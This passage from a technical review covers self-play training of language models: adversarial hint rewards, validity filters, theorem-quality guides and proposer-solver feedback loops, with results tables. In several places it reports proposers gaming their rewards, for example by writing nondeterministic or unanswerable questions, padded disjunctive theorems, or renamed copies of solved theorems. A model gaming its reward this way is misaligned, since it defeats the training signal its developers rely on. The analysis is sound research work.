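Seirênes, in which the adversary writes misleading hints, uses a much cheaper reference: the solver's own attempts without a hint. Let c be the clean success rate over eight attempts and s the success rate over eight attempts with the hint. Zhang and colleagues give the hint the reward

gap = c − s

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the reward lies between −(1 − c) and c. The range depends on the question:

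| Right without the hint | Right with the hint | Gap reward | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.125 |
| 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −0.25 | −0.875 | 0.125 |

In the first case, the solver answers an easy question correctly despite the hint, and the adversary is not penalized. In the second, the hint causes a solver that otherwise gets the problem right to fail, and the adversary earns a large reward. In the third, the solver would probably have failed anyway, so the adversary earns little. In the last, the solver does better with the hint than without it, and the adversary is penalized.

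PAIRED compares two agents on the same task, whereas Seirênes compares the same model on two versions of a task. Seirênes therefore has no second agent that can fall behind or get too far ahead, and the comparison stays up to date as the solver improves. But this comparison isn't available for a proposer that writes its own questions.

Seirênes trains the shared model in three separate streams: attempts without hints, the hints themselves, and attempts with hints. For each hint, it uses the gap directly as the advantage and averages the update over the hint's words so that long hints don't count for more. GRPO compares each attempt with a hint only to the other seven attempts given the same hint.

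Each stream has its own queue. The system discards outputs with zero advantage and stores the rest until it has enough for an update: 128 groups of attempts without hints, 256 hints, or 128 groups of attempts with hints. It also discards results more than three updates old. Zhang and colleagues separate the streams because a different share of each passes the zero-advantage filter. A common batch would also mix rewards that mean different things.

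Zhang and colleagues claim that the gap reward prevents over-penalisation, and the solver dominance that results from it, without hand-tuned curricula or extra stabilising tricks. They base this claim on the reward's range. When a question is too hard, c is low, so the adversary can earn little by making the solver fail. When a question is too easy, c and s are both high, so the update is small.

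### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven sets of mathematics problems without hints. They also trained each model on the same budget using DAPO, the method that discards questions the solver always or never gets right. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes | Gain from Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% | 10.2 points |
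| 7 billion | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% | 9.1 points |
| 30 billion | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% | 7.2 points |

The 7-billion-parameter model starts so much lower because it belongs to an older generation. Seirênes beat DAPO by 3.8 to 5.9 points. For the smallest model, the strongest equal-budget competitor was Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, which reached 53.7%.

Because Seirênes makes 24 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the extra attempts alone explain the improvement. They trained three versions for 40 hours on identical hardware: DAPO with eight attempts per problem, DAPO with 24, and Seirênes. On the one test they followed, the AIME 2025 competition, Seirênes improved faster than both versions of DAPO, reached the highest final accuracy and was still improving when the time ran out. The comparison is fair because the 40 hours include the time spent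 writing hints as well as the additional attempts. It shows that practicing with misleading hints was a better use of the hardware than more ordinary practice, at least on this test.

Accuracy also rose with the number of hints per problem. One hint was much better than none, two were better still, and four were best, but using four took more resources than Zhang and colleagues had for full training runs.

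The adversary learned to write plausible but misleading mathematical hints. A typical hint starts with a valid step and then adds a false assumption, such as treating a local equality in a geometry problem as a symmetry of the whole figure. When Zhang and colleagues gave hints from the 4-billion-parameter model to two much stronger models, GPT-5.1's average accuracy fell by 3.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 5.2. These drops suggest that training had not damaged the adversary, because a damaged adversary would produce noise, which would be unlikely to mislead models that had never trained against that adversary.

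The training also made the solver harder to distract. On altered versions of competition problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.2%. On three sets of questions with irrelevant material added, the average loss of accuracy fell from 10.5 to 8.1 points. The improvement came from the two multiple-choice sets, while the loss on the third, elementary word problems, stayed at about 3 points.

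Zhang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model for about three times as long as in the main experiments, with 699 main updates and about 2,100 updates across the three streams. Accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions kept improving. The solver still did worse with hints than without them, so the adversary had not run out of effective attacks. The adversary's entropy stayed above the solver's. Although the run had no KL penalty, the KL estimates, which here measure how far the model moved in an update, never exceeded 0.003, and the size of the gradients stayed below 0.85.

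The KL estimates and gradients show that no update was very large, but they don't rule out one-sided dominance, because the advantages would vanish and the gradients would also be small if one player always won. The continuing gap and the rising accuracy are much better evidence that both players were still learning. But this was a single run with one model, and without a second run using a different adversary reward, we can't tell whether the gap reward was responsible.

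### What the clean rate does for the adversary

The gap reward, c − s, adds the clean success rate c to the plain reward −s. The clean rate comes from attempts that the hint didn't affect, so it acts as a per-question baseline and doesn't change the adversary's expected update, by the earlier proof about per-question constants. With fresh samples and no filtering, c − s, −s and 1 − s all train the adversary towards the same hints on average, and the clean rate can help only by making individual updates less noisy.

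It does this quite well. A harmless hint leaves the solver's true chance of success unchanged, so ideally its reward would always be 0 and cause no update. The table shows the typical size (root mean square) of its actual reward, with eight attempts for each estimate.

| True chance of success | 1 − s | −s | Gap reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
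| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the three rewards, only the gap reward stays small at every level of difficulty. It equals 1 − s when the clean rate is 1 and −s when the clean rate is 0, so at each end it behaves like whichever plain reward is less noisy there.

But the claim about over-penalisation concerns easy questions, where 1 − s works as well as the gap reward because both give a failed attack 0. On these questions, the gap reward improves only on rewards such as −s and 1 − 2s, which impose losses the adversary can't avoid. Its advantage over 1 − s is on harder questions, where 1 − s gives the adversary credit for failures that would have happened without the attack.

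The remaining noise is large compared with the effect of most hints. If the solver's true chance is 50% with or without the hint, each success rate has a variance of 0.25/8, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/8 + 0.25/8) = 0.25

This harmless hint receives a nonzero reward 80% of the time, positive as often as negative, and earns +0.25 or more 23% of the time. Averaging over several attempts does reduce the noise, as Zhang and colleagues say, since the reward's standard deviation would be 0.71 with one attempt on each side. But in the 4-billion-parameter model's run, the average gap over a whole batch was above 0.03 in 56% of steps and above 0.05 in only 19%. A few strong hints may account for much of that average, but the typical hint probably has a true effect well below 0.25. The adversary therefore has to train on many similar hints before it can learn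 which ones work.

An error in the clean rate also shifts the rewards for both of a question's hints in the same direction. Suppose the solver's true chance is 50%, but by luck it gets six of eight right without a hint. Both rewards are then 0.25 too high, and the algorithm reinforces both hints even if neither had any effect.

A group-relative update would remove this shared error, but it would remove the clean rate as well. If the algorithm compares several hints for the same question and s̄ is the average success rate under them, the advantage of hint i before any scaling is

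(c − sᵢ) − (c − s̄) = s̄ − sᵢ

The clean rate cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the spread. Zhang and colleagues suggest an update like this for runs with many hints per question. In such a run, the rewards c − s, −s and 1 − s would produce identical updates, and the comparison between hints would protect the adversary on easy questions with any of the three.

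The gap reward therefore saves compute in practice. Eight hints per question with eight attempts each would take 64 attempts, whereas two hints would take 16. The attempts without hints add nothing to these totals, since training the solver requires them anyway. The clean rate is a reasonable baseline even with a single hint, when there is no group to compare against.

### An adversary that loses nothing and learns nothing

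If every hint fails on every easy question, the adversary's rewards on those questions are all zero. The adversary doesn't get worse, but it also gets no information about which hints came closest to working or what to try next. If the solver resists all hints on all questions, it dominates the adversary. The gap reward removes one possible cause of this dominance but can't end it.

The reward does reinforce weak hints a little. A hint that lowers the solver's chance of success from 100% to 95% earns 0.05 on average and never less than zero, so the adversary can gradually build on it. A hint with no effect earns zero, which gives the adversary nothing to build on. A negative reward would at least push the adversary away from what it had just tried, which helped the learners in the experiments by Chung and colleagues.

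If the adversary runs out of effective hints, Seirênes becomes ordinary practice for the solver, though new attacks could still appear by chance or as the shared model changes. Zhang and colleagues' claim is more convincing if "collapse" means damage to the adversary than if it means the solver always winning.

### Three other safeguards

The experiments also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of three rules for selecting data. Balancing the training set by difficulty limits the share of questions on which either player starts with no chance of success.

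The zero-advantage filter drops hints that earn a reward of zero, so the system updates the adversary only once the queue holds 256 hints with nonzero rewards. Failed hints on easy questions therefore make updates less frequent, whereas without the filter they would take up places in the batch and make the average update smaller. The strength of each update depends on the hints that remain. If 80% of hints earned zero, for example, the system would need five times as many hints to fill the queue, but the update would be as strong as before.

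The third rule retires mastered questions by sampling them less often, so the adversary rarely gets the same easy question again. These questions are the first case in the table of gap rewards, where the reward is supposed to protect the adversary. The rule selects them accurately. When Zhang and colleagues retested the retired questions without hints, the solver got 98.9% of attempts right.

Retirement could also help keep the average gap from shrinking. The 4-billion-parameter model mastered about half of its questions during training. If hints had no effect on those and lowered the success rate by 0.06 on the rest, the average gap would be about 0.03 over all questions but 0.06 over the unmastered ones. A system that mostly samples unmastered questions can therefore show a steady gap even as the adversary loses its effect on a growing share of the original questions.

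No published comparison varies the adversary's reward. Zhang and colleagues vary compute, the number of hints, and whether the hints stay fixed or evolve, and they leave other adversary rewards to future work. The most useful new experiment would compare c − s, 1 − s and −s in otherwise identical runs that keep mastered questions in the pool. If penalties on easy questions damage the adversary, its entropy should rise and its hints should become less effective under −s but not under the other two. Larger batches should then reduce the damage, because the three rewards differ only in their noise.

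## Filtering questions instead of adjusting the reward

All the rewards above act on questions already in training. Designers can also add a validity filter, a check that each generated question must pass before the system trains on it. Pu and colleagues, who call this filter a data gate, argue that it determines whether self-play collapses, and that researchers have focused too much on rewards.

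### How a filter differs from a penalty

Filtering a question removes it from training, so it updates neither the proposer nor the solver. A penalty makes the proposer less likely to write such a question, but the solver may still train on it. This difference matters most for the solver, because an invalid question may have a wrong answer key or no answer at all. Training on it then reinforces mistakes, even if the proposer's reward was low.

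Some systems filter questions only for the solver. In *WIST* (2026), the proposer writes several questions about a web document, and a rule-based check removes those that are malformed or impossible to verify. The solver trains on one of the remaining questions, while the proposer trains on all of its questions, including the invalid ones, which earn a penalty. In *CompassPlay*, the coding proposer receives a fixed penalty for questions that are too easy or too hard, while the theorem-proving version leaves them out of the proposer's batch.

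Giving an invalid question a reward of zero has the same effect as leaving it out only if the algorithm uses no baseline. Suppose a proposer writes one invalid question, which earns 0, and three valid ones, which earn 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.45, so the invalid question has an advantage of −0.45 and the question that earned 0.4 has an advantage of −0.05. If the system leaves the invalid question out, the average rises to 0.6 and the other three have advantages of −0.2, 0 and +0.2.

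*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero reward of this kind. The proposer writes practical optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that meets nutritional targets, along with the equations and the code to solve them. Standard optimization software then tries to solve the equations. If the equations have no best solution, the proposer earns 0 and the solver never sees the problem. Both roles learn by GRPO, so the check filters the solver's problems and also penalizes the proposer whenever other problems in the group earn more.

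### Seven runs with and without a filter

Pu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play both proposer and solver in a game modeled on Absolute Zero. The proposer writes a Python program, and the solver predicts what it prints. The filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it finishes without an error and prints the same output both times. Without the filter, the pool accepts anything the software can read as a proposal. The pool starts with 32 example tasks and holds up to 16,384, and the solver practices on a mix of new and old ones.

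The experiment also varied where the rewards got their answers. The solver's reward took one of two forms:

- With true answers, an attempt earns 1 if it matches Python's output and 0 otherwise.
- With agreement, an attempt earns the share of the 16 attempts at the same question that gave the same answer. If ten attempts agree, each of the ten earns 10/16.

The proposer always earned 1 − s, with s measured over eight attempts. In some runs the trainer checked the attempts against Python's output, and in others against the output the proposer had claimed.

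Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) with x = 2 and y = −5 gives −2. The model had never seen this language before training, and every expression that runs outputs exactly one whole number. So Python's quirks can't explain a collapse that also occurs in this language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
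|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True answers | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed answers | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True answers | True answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed answers | True answers | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True answers | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed answers | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

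On Python, all three filtered runs learned, even when neither reward used a true answer, while all four unfiltered runs fell almost to zero. The unfiltered runs also collapsed on two related skills, working out an input from an output and writing programs. The artificial-language figures are less precise because each comes from 150 test expressions, which gives a standard error of about four points. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 0.53 to about 0.6 is only around twice the standard error.

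The agreement reward fails without a filter because it is highest when all 16 attempts give the same answer, right or wrong. Once that happens, every advantage is zero and the solver gets no signal to correct its wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the filter, the difference reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed almost completely on answers that were nearly all wrong. With the filter, the difference stayed near zero. Under this reward, bad questions earned more than good ones because the solver found it easiest to agree on them.

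Solvers trained on true answers failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on chance or on details of the computer, such as the order in which Python prints the members of a set. The recorded output is then only one of several possible, and careful reasoning can't predict it. This explains why the solver would stop learning, but not why it got so much worse. If the reward had carried no information, accuracy should have stayed near 0.14. The solver may have learned stock answers that suit faulty programs but are wrong for sound ones.

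### When the proposer knows the true answers

Two of the unfiltered runs differ only in the proposer's reward, and both train the solver on agreement among its own answers. On Python, the run whose proposer was scored against true answers collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that this proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver reaches a unanimous answer fastest. The solver receives the proposer's questions but not the true answers, so it still has nothing to correct it.

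The reward formula suggests another reason. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts. If the trainer measures s against the true answer, s = 0 and the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1, so training favors questions on which the solver is unanimous and wrong. If the trainer measures s against the proposer's own claim, the proposer may well have made the same mistake, since it is the same model as the solver, and its reward is then 0. A difficulty-band reward would be 0 in both cases.

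The paradox concerns speed on one task. Both Python runs ended near zero. In the artificial language, the proposer with true answers ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the evidence that access to the true answers does harm is fairly weak. With the filter on, the same combination of rewards reached 0.67.

### A filter that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a filter that admits a fixed share of the programs it should reject. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100%, using the version in which neither reward uses true answers.

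At a leak of 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training questions jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out output-prediction problems barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%. A trainer who watched only the average over several kinds of test problem would have missed this collapse in the skill being trained. At the 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

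These thresholds probably don't carry over to other systems, because the leak rate isn't the share of bad questions in the pool. If a share v of the proposals is valid and the filter admits a share ε of the rest, the bad share of what it admits is

ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v))

If a filter admits 5% of invalid questions, about 5% of the admitted questions are bad when half of the proposals are valid, but 49% are bad when only one in twenty is valid. Letting through even a small share of invalid questions is therefore most dangerous when the proposer is weak, as it often is at the start of training.

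Loosening the filter later didn't help either. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. The run kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 the figures were 0.481 and 0.686. Oddly, the run with a 5% leak from the start had stayed at 0.668. Either late leaks are worse than early ones or single runs vary a great deal, and it is hard to tell which without repeated runs.

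### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability under every reward they tested, and that no reward they tested is enough without one. This fairly describes the Python results, but it doesn't show that filters matter more than rewards in general, because the rewards differed only in whether they used true answers. No proposer had a difficulty-band or gap reward, so the experiment can't show how these would have done without a filter. A band reward would at least have given no reward for programs whose output the solver never predicted correctly, but a program that prints one of two outputs at random would still have received a good reward.

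The results in the artificial language also limit the conclusion. Without the filter, solvers trained on agreement collapsed but solvers trained on true answers did not, so the solver's reward made the difference. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a filter, because an expression can't have two outputs. Their reply is reasonable, and it suggests that true answers protect the solver only if each question has exactly one. Even then, the two runs trained on true answers only held their starting level, at 0.50 and 0.58.

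The filter also relies on an outside check, because it has to run every program in Python. Even the filtered runs with no true answers in their rewards therefore depended on Python to tell good questions from bad. The experiment compares two uses of this check, and using it before training worked much better than using it only to score the results.

Stability wasn't enough for continued learning. Late in training, the strict filter admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs to the pool, or about one new question from the 128 proposals at each step. The best run learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old questions until about step 440, and then stalled. A looser filter did not raise the share of eligible questions until training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues infer that new questions were scarce because too few proposals matched the solver's level. Difficulty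 rewards are meant to solve this problem, so the reward may well have limited learning in the filtered runs.

Other experiments show that the reward matters when the filter stays the same. *CompassPlay* improved on Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by changing only the proposer's reward. Using the cosine in the reward gave scores of 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the plain inner product, with one run each.

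Jiang and colleagues found a larger effect. With no proposer training, their model averaged 75.1% on six benchmarks. Giving the proposer a pass-or-fail reward for correct output raised the average to 76.7%. Their full reward, which also scores a problem's structure, for example how many of its constraints share variables, raised it to 81.6%.

### Testing whether a question has an answer

Programs are easy to filter because a computer can run them. Most questions about the world can't be checked against the record of a program's execution, but *Tempo-Zero* (2026) takes the true answers to its questions about videos from such a record. Its filter checks that exactly one of the options is correct and that the question doesn't give the answer away.

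In Search Self-play, the proposer could win by writing a question that doesn't lead to the intended answer. Lu and colleagues prevent this with a filter that includes an answerability test. In this test, a model has to reach the answer from the proposer's documents and some unrelated ones. A question that passes can still be hard, because the real solver has to find the evidence itself. They first tried to train the proposer for answerability and difficulty at the same time, but found this inefficient and switched to the filter.

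They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the test and with different numbers of unrelated documents. The table shows its average accuracy on three sets of general questions and four sets that require several search steps.

| Answerability test | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| No test | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| No unrelated documents | 58.5% | 38.2% |
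| One unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| Four unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Seven unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Without the test, self-play achieved almost nothing. But the model didn't collapse as it did in the Python experiment, perhaps because the simpler rules about format and length still applied and the solver's reward used a known answer rather than agreement.

The unrelated documents help catch questions that make sense only to a model that has seen the proposer's documents. For example, a proposer given five biographies can ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model that sees only those five can answer, but adding other people's biographies is likely to change the answer, so the question fails the test. With seven unrelated documents, the test seems to have confused the checking model too often, and the multi-step score fell below its starting level.

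Some bad questions still pass the filter. In one example, the whole question was "Temptations singer" and the intended answer was Otis Williams. The group has had many singers, but the checking model could guess Williams because the proposer's documents were mostly about him. The solver answered David Ruffin in one of its two attempts and Otis Williams in the other, so the question appeared to be of medium difficulty, which a difficulty-band reward favors.

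By default, Lu and colleagues used an outside model to check the questions, although the solver is meant to check them itself. The outside model has 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model in these comparisons. They made the test strict and accepted that it would reject some good questions.

Strict filters leave gaps in the training batch, and how a system fills them affects its results. Lu and colleagues' model averaged 44.4% when it reused any earlier valid question, 42.4% when it wrote new questions until the batch was full, and 41.4% when it used dummy problems. Emptying the store of old questions every ten steps raised the average to 48.7%, probably because the solver could practice each question several times without memorizing it.

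### A difficulty filter that lets in bad questions

Filtering questions by difficulty can lower the share that are valid. R-Zero, the mathematics system that treats the most common answer as correct, trains its solver only on questions where the solver's answers show a moderate level of agreement. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check the validity of 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.6% were judged valid.

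These figures imply that a valid question was only about 58% as likely to pass as an invalid one. Solvers tend to give conflicting answers to a question with a missing condition or a contradiction, so a filter that selects for partial disagreement favors such questions. As the solver gets better at sound questions, it answers more of them consistently, and the filter removes those as too easy.

Li and colleagues tested how invalid questions affect the solver by training it on two versions of a 1,273-question set. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. After training, the solver averaged 46.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. The untrained model scored 46.2%, so the invalid questions eliminated nearly all of the benefit of training but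 did not make the model worse. However, the experiment tests repairing invalid questions, whereas a filter would only remove them. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would show how much of the gain comes from removing the invalid ones.

R-Quest teaches the solver to recognize invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labeled. If at least five of nine responses mark a question as invalid, the solver doesn't train on it and the proposer earns a negative reward. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points higher than the untrained model in mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points lower. R-Quest also withholds reward from questions that repeat others in the batch, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the validity check. The result does show that self-play can keep improving a model for ten rounds without running any programs, given some initial help from a stronger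 model.

### Questions that are valid but useless

A question can pass every validity check and still teach nothing worthwhile. Bailey and colleagues met this problem even though Lean checks every proof. Their third model, the guide, whose score multiplies the proposer's difficulty reward, is meant to prevent it. It judges how useful each new theorem is for proving the unsolved theorem that prompted it, and gives three marks:

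- relevance, from 0 for an unrelated and trivial theorem or a renamed copy to 5 for one that would make the original much easier
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4
- redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise

The score is then

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0 regardless of the other marks. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary premises therefore scores 6 out of a possible 8.

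Unlike a validity filter, the guide's score affects only the proposer, so the solver can still train on a theorem that the guide scores low. The score acts more slowly than a filter because it changes which theorems the proposer writes later.

Without the guide, the proposer produced many more theorems that the solver could prove, but they became strange. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% in the original set, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one part is true, so it can be provable but still take enough work to earn a good difficulty reward. The projected final share of solved problems was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This gain of 1.6 points is modest, since Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The problem appeared only after about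 four million generated outputs, so shorter experiments might never show it.

The guide has its own drawbacks. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions by watching a long trial run, noting what was wrong with the theorems, and telling the guide to give theorems with those faults lower scores. They also expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of question that helps will change as the solver improves.

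### Which failures a filter can prevent

Filtering is the right fix when the problem is questions without a single correct answer. It stops the proposer from winning with impossible questions, and it prevents a solver that learns from agreement among answers from settling on answers to nonsense. If the filter also leaves rejected questions out of the proposer's update, it avoids the kind of collapse that followed the penalty of 0.1 in Search Self-play. But the proposer then learns nothing directly from its invalid questions and improves only through rewards for valid ones.

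A validity filter can't ensure that questions are at the right level. It admits trivial questions as well as useful ones, and if all the valid questions are too easy or too hard, the solver stops learning. It also can't fix a problem in the solver. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues where the solver's entropy collapsed, the proposer had almost no reward to learn from, even though Lean checked every proof. Copies can pass the filter too. In *CompassPlay*, the proposer learned to rename theorems that the solver had already proved.

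Games that use fixed questions with known answers have a built-in filter. In Seirênes, a hint can mislead the solver but can't change the problem or its answer, so the adversary can't win by making the question impossible. This may account for some of the stability that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the gap reward. The protection depends on the quality of the questions, though. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean, after removing those that a prover could show to be false. GPT-5 mini still judged about a third of them to be unprovable, and they removed those too. A false theorem in Lean only wastes attempts, but a wrong answer key in a game like Seirênes would do more harm, because a hint that led the solver to the right answer would count as a successful attack.

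## When each player's learning misleads the other

Even when the questions are sound and the reward favors the right difficulty, the proposer can learn the wrong thing because the solver keeps changing. The proposer's reward depends on how the current solver performs, so every solver update changes which questions earn the most. An update that was right against an earlier version of the opponent can be wrong against the current one. This moving-target problem differs from one-sided dominance, in which the advantages vanish, because both players still get a signal, though an outdated one.

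This problem affects the proposer more than the solver when each task is graded against a true answer. That answer stays correct however the proposer changes, so at worst the solver's earlier lessons become less useful. But if the answer key comes from the solver's own majority vote, the solver's updates can change the key, so the answers it is trained to give can change too.

### A push towards the wrong difficulty

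Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove that the problem can occur in a very simple model. Each question has a difficulty d, the solver has an ability a, and the solver's chance of success is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

The solver's chance of success, s, is one half when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. The proposer's reward, −|s − 1/2|, is highest at that point, as in R-Zero.

Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and nearly all the questions have a difficulty of 0.4. The solver succeeds 40% of the time, so the questions are slightly too hard and training pushes the proposer towards easier ones. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 1. It now solves 65% of the same questions, so the proposer should have been pushed towards harder ones. The table shows what happens if the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.3.

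| Solver's ability | Success at difficulty 0.4 | Success at difficulty 0.3 | Change in the proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before its update) | 0.40 | 0.43 | from −0.10 to −0.07 |
| 1 (after its update) | 0.65 | 0.67 | from −0.15 to −0.17 |

The same step by the proposer raises its reward measured against the old solver and lowers its reward measured against the new one. Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the questions cluster around one difficulty, the solver improves by more than the proposer's lead (the amount by which question difficulty exceeds solver ability), and the proposer's step is small enough. The result also holds in the reverse case, where the solver gets worse and the questions were slightly too easy.

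### What the theorem leaves open

The second condition excludes many cases, because the solver's improvement changes which push is right only when the questions were slightly too hard. If the questions had a difficulty of 1.5, the solver would succeed 18% of the time before its update and 38% after it, so a push towards easier questions would be right both times. If the questions were already too easy, they would become easier still as the solver improved, so a push towards harder ones would remain right.

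The range of success rates affected by the reversal depends on how far the solver moves before the proposer measures it again. If the solver's ability rises by 1, the reversal affects questions with success rates between 0.27 and 0.50. If the solver covers the same distance in 15 equal steps and the proposer measures it after each one, the range shrinks to between 0.483 and 0.50. Eight attempts per question are too few to distinguish those rates from one half. Fan and colleagues write that large learning rates don't cause the reversal. This is true of the proposer's learning rate, because the reversal can occur however small the proposer's step is. But a smaller solver step makes the reversal rarer and less harmful.

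The theorem also covers only a single step, so it doesn't prove that training oscillates or collapses. Suppose that in each round the proposer fully adapts to the latest solver, and the solver's ability then rises by 1. The solver ends every round succeeding on 73% of the questions. The proposer is always one round behind, but the questions keep getting harder and the solver keeps improving.

A proposer that learns slowly can do much worse. In this model, the slope of its reward with respect to difficulty is s(1 − s), where s is the solver's success rate. The slope falls from 0.25 at a success rate of one half to about 0.05 at 0.95, so the proposer has less incentive to catch up as the solver gets further ahead. A solver that keeps improving can therefore come to dominate.

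### Difficulty swings in R-Zero

To look for the problem in real training, Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, which trains its players in alternating blocks. The proposer trains against a frozen solver, and a new solver then trains on the proposer's questions. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports that R-Zero's original three rounds totaled 15 proposer steps and 45 solver steps. If the rounds were equal, the solver took 15 steps in each round after the proposer last measured it.

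Fan and colleagues then tested every round's solver on every round's questions, using answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In a healthy run, later questions should be harder for any given solver, and later solvers should do better on any given questions. Neither pattern held consistently. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth's were harder than the fourth's. Solvers' accuracy on questions from their own round averaged about 0.443 and did not converge towards 0.5.

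The difficulty of R-Zero's questions was unstable in this run, but these results don't show that the reversal in the theorem caused the instability. If the third proposer's questions were too hard for the third solver, easier questions in the fourth round would have been a correct response, or perhaps an overcorrection. The average of 0.443 isn't clearly off target either, because R-Zero rewards agreement rather than accuracy. The correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so a solver whose answers agree half the time will be right less than half the time if some of its majority answers are wrong.

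Bad questions could also produce swings. Li and colleagues found that the share of valid questions in R-Zero fell by nearly half over five rounds. A solver trained on wrong answer keys may well get worse at earlier questions, even if the proposer's target doesn't change. The rerun included no comparison with true answers or a fixed solver, so we can't tell these causes apart.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that both players kept improving in the similar test of SPICE described earlier. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* reports a similar trend for Absolute Zero. The trained solver and an untrained model each made eight attempts at 800 questions collected from different stages of training, and the later questions were harder. Neither SPICE nor Absolute Zero takes its answer key from a majority vote.

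### Training the proposer against a fixed solver

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to stop the proposer's target from moving. Their method, DARC (Decoupled Asymmetric Reasoning Curriculum), trains the two players one after the other:

1. The proposer receives a document and a target success rate t, which is 0.8 for easy questions, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for hard. A fixed copy of the original model attempts each question, and the proposer earns 1 − |s − t|. A question that isn't based on the document earns −1.
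2. The trained proposer, now frozen, writes up to 60,000 questions, divided equally among the three levels. The solver trains on them in order from easy to hard.

For example, a question that the fixed model solves a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.95 if the proposer was asked for a hard question and 0.45 if it was asked for an easy one. Apart from sampling noise, the reward for a given question doesn't change during training, so the reversal in the theorem can't occur.

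DARC also changes how the answer key is produced. The solver first answers each question eight times with the document in view, and its most common answer becomes the key if at least 30% of the attempts agree on it. The solver then has to reach the same answer without the document. The key still changes during training, because the solver that produces it is also learning.

The table shows average accuracy on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

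| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 41.9% | 48.2% | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 49.9% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 35.2% | 38.4% | 40.6% |

SPICE is the fairest comparison for DARC because Fan and colleagues ran it themselves with the same documents and prompts, whereas R-Zero uses no documents. DARC scores 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than SPICE, and its accuracy on a separate validation set rose steadily throughout training. But the difficulty level changed at around steps 32 and 64, so the run probably lasted only about 100 steps, which is too short to show much about long-term stability.

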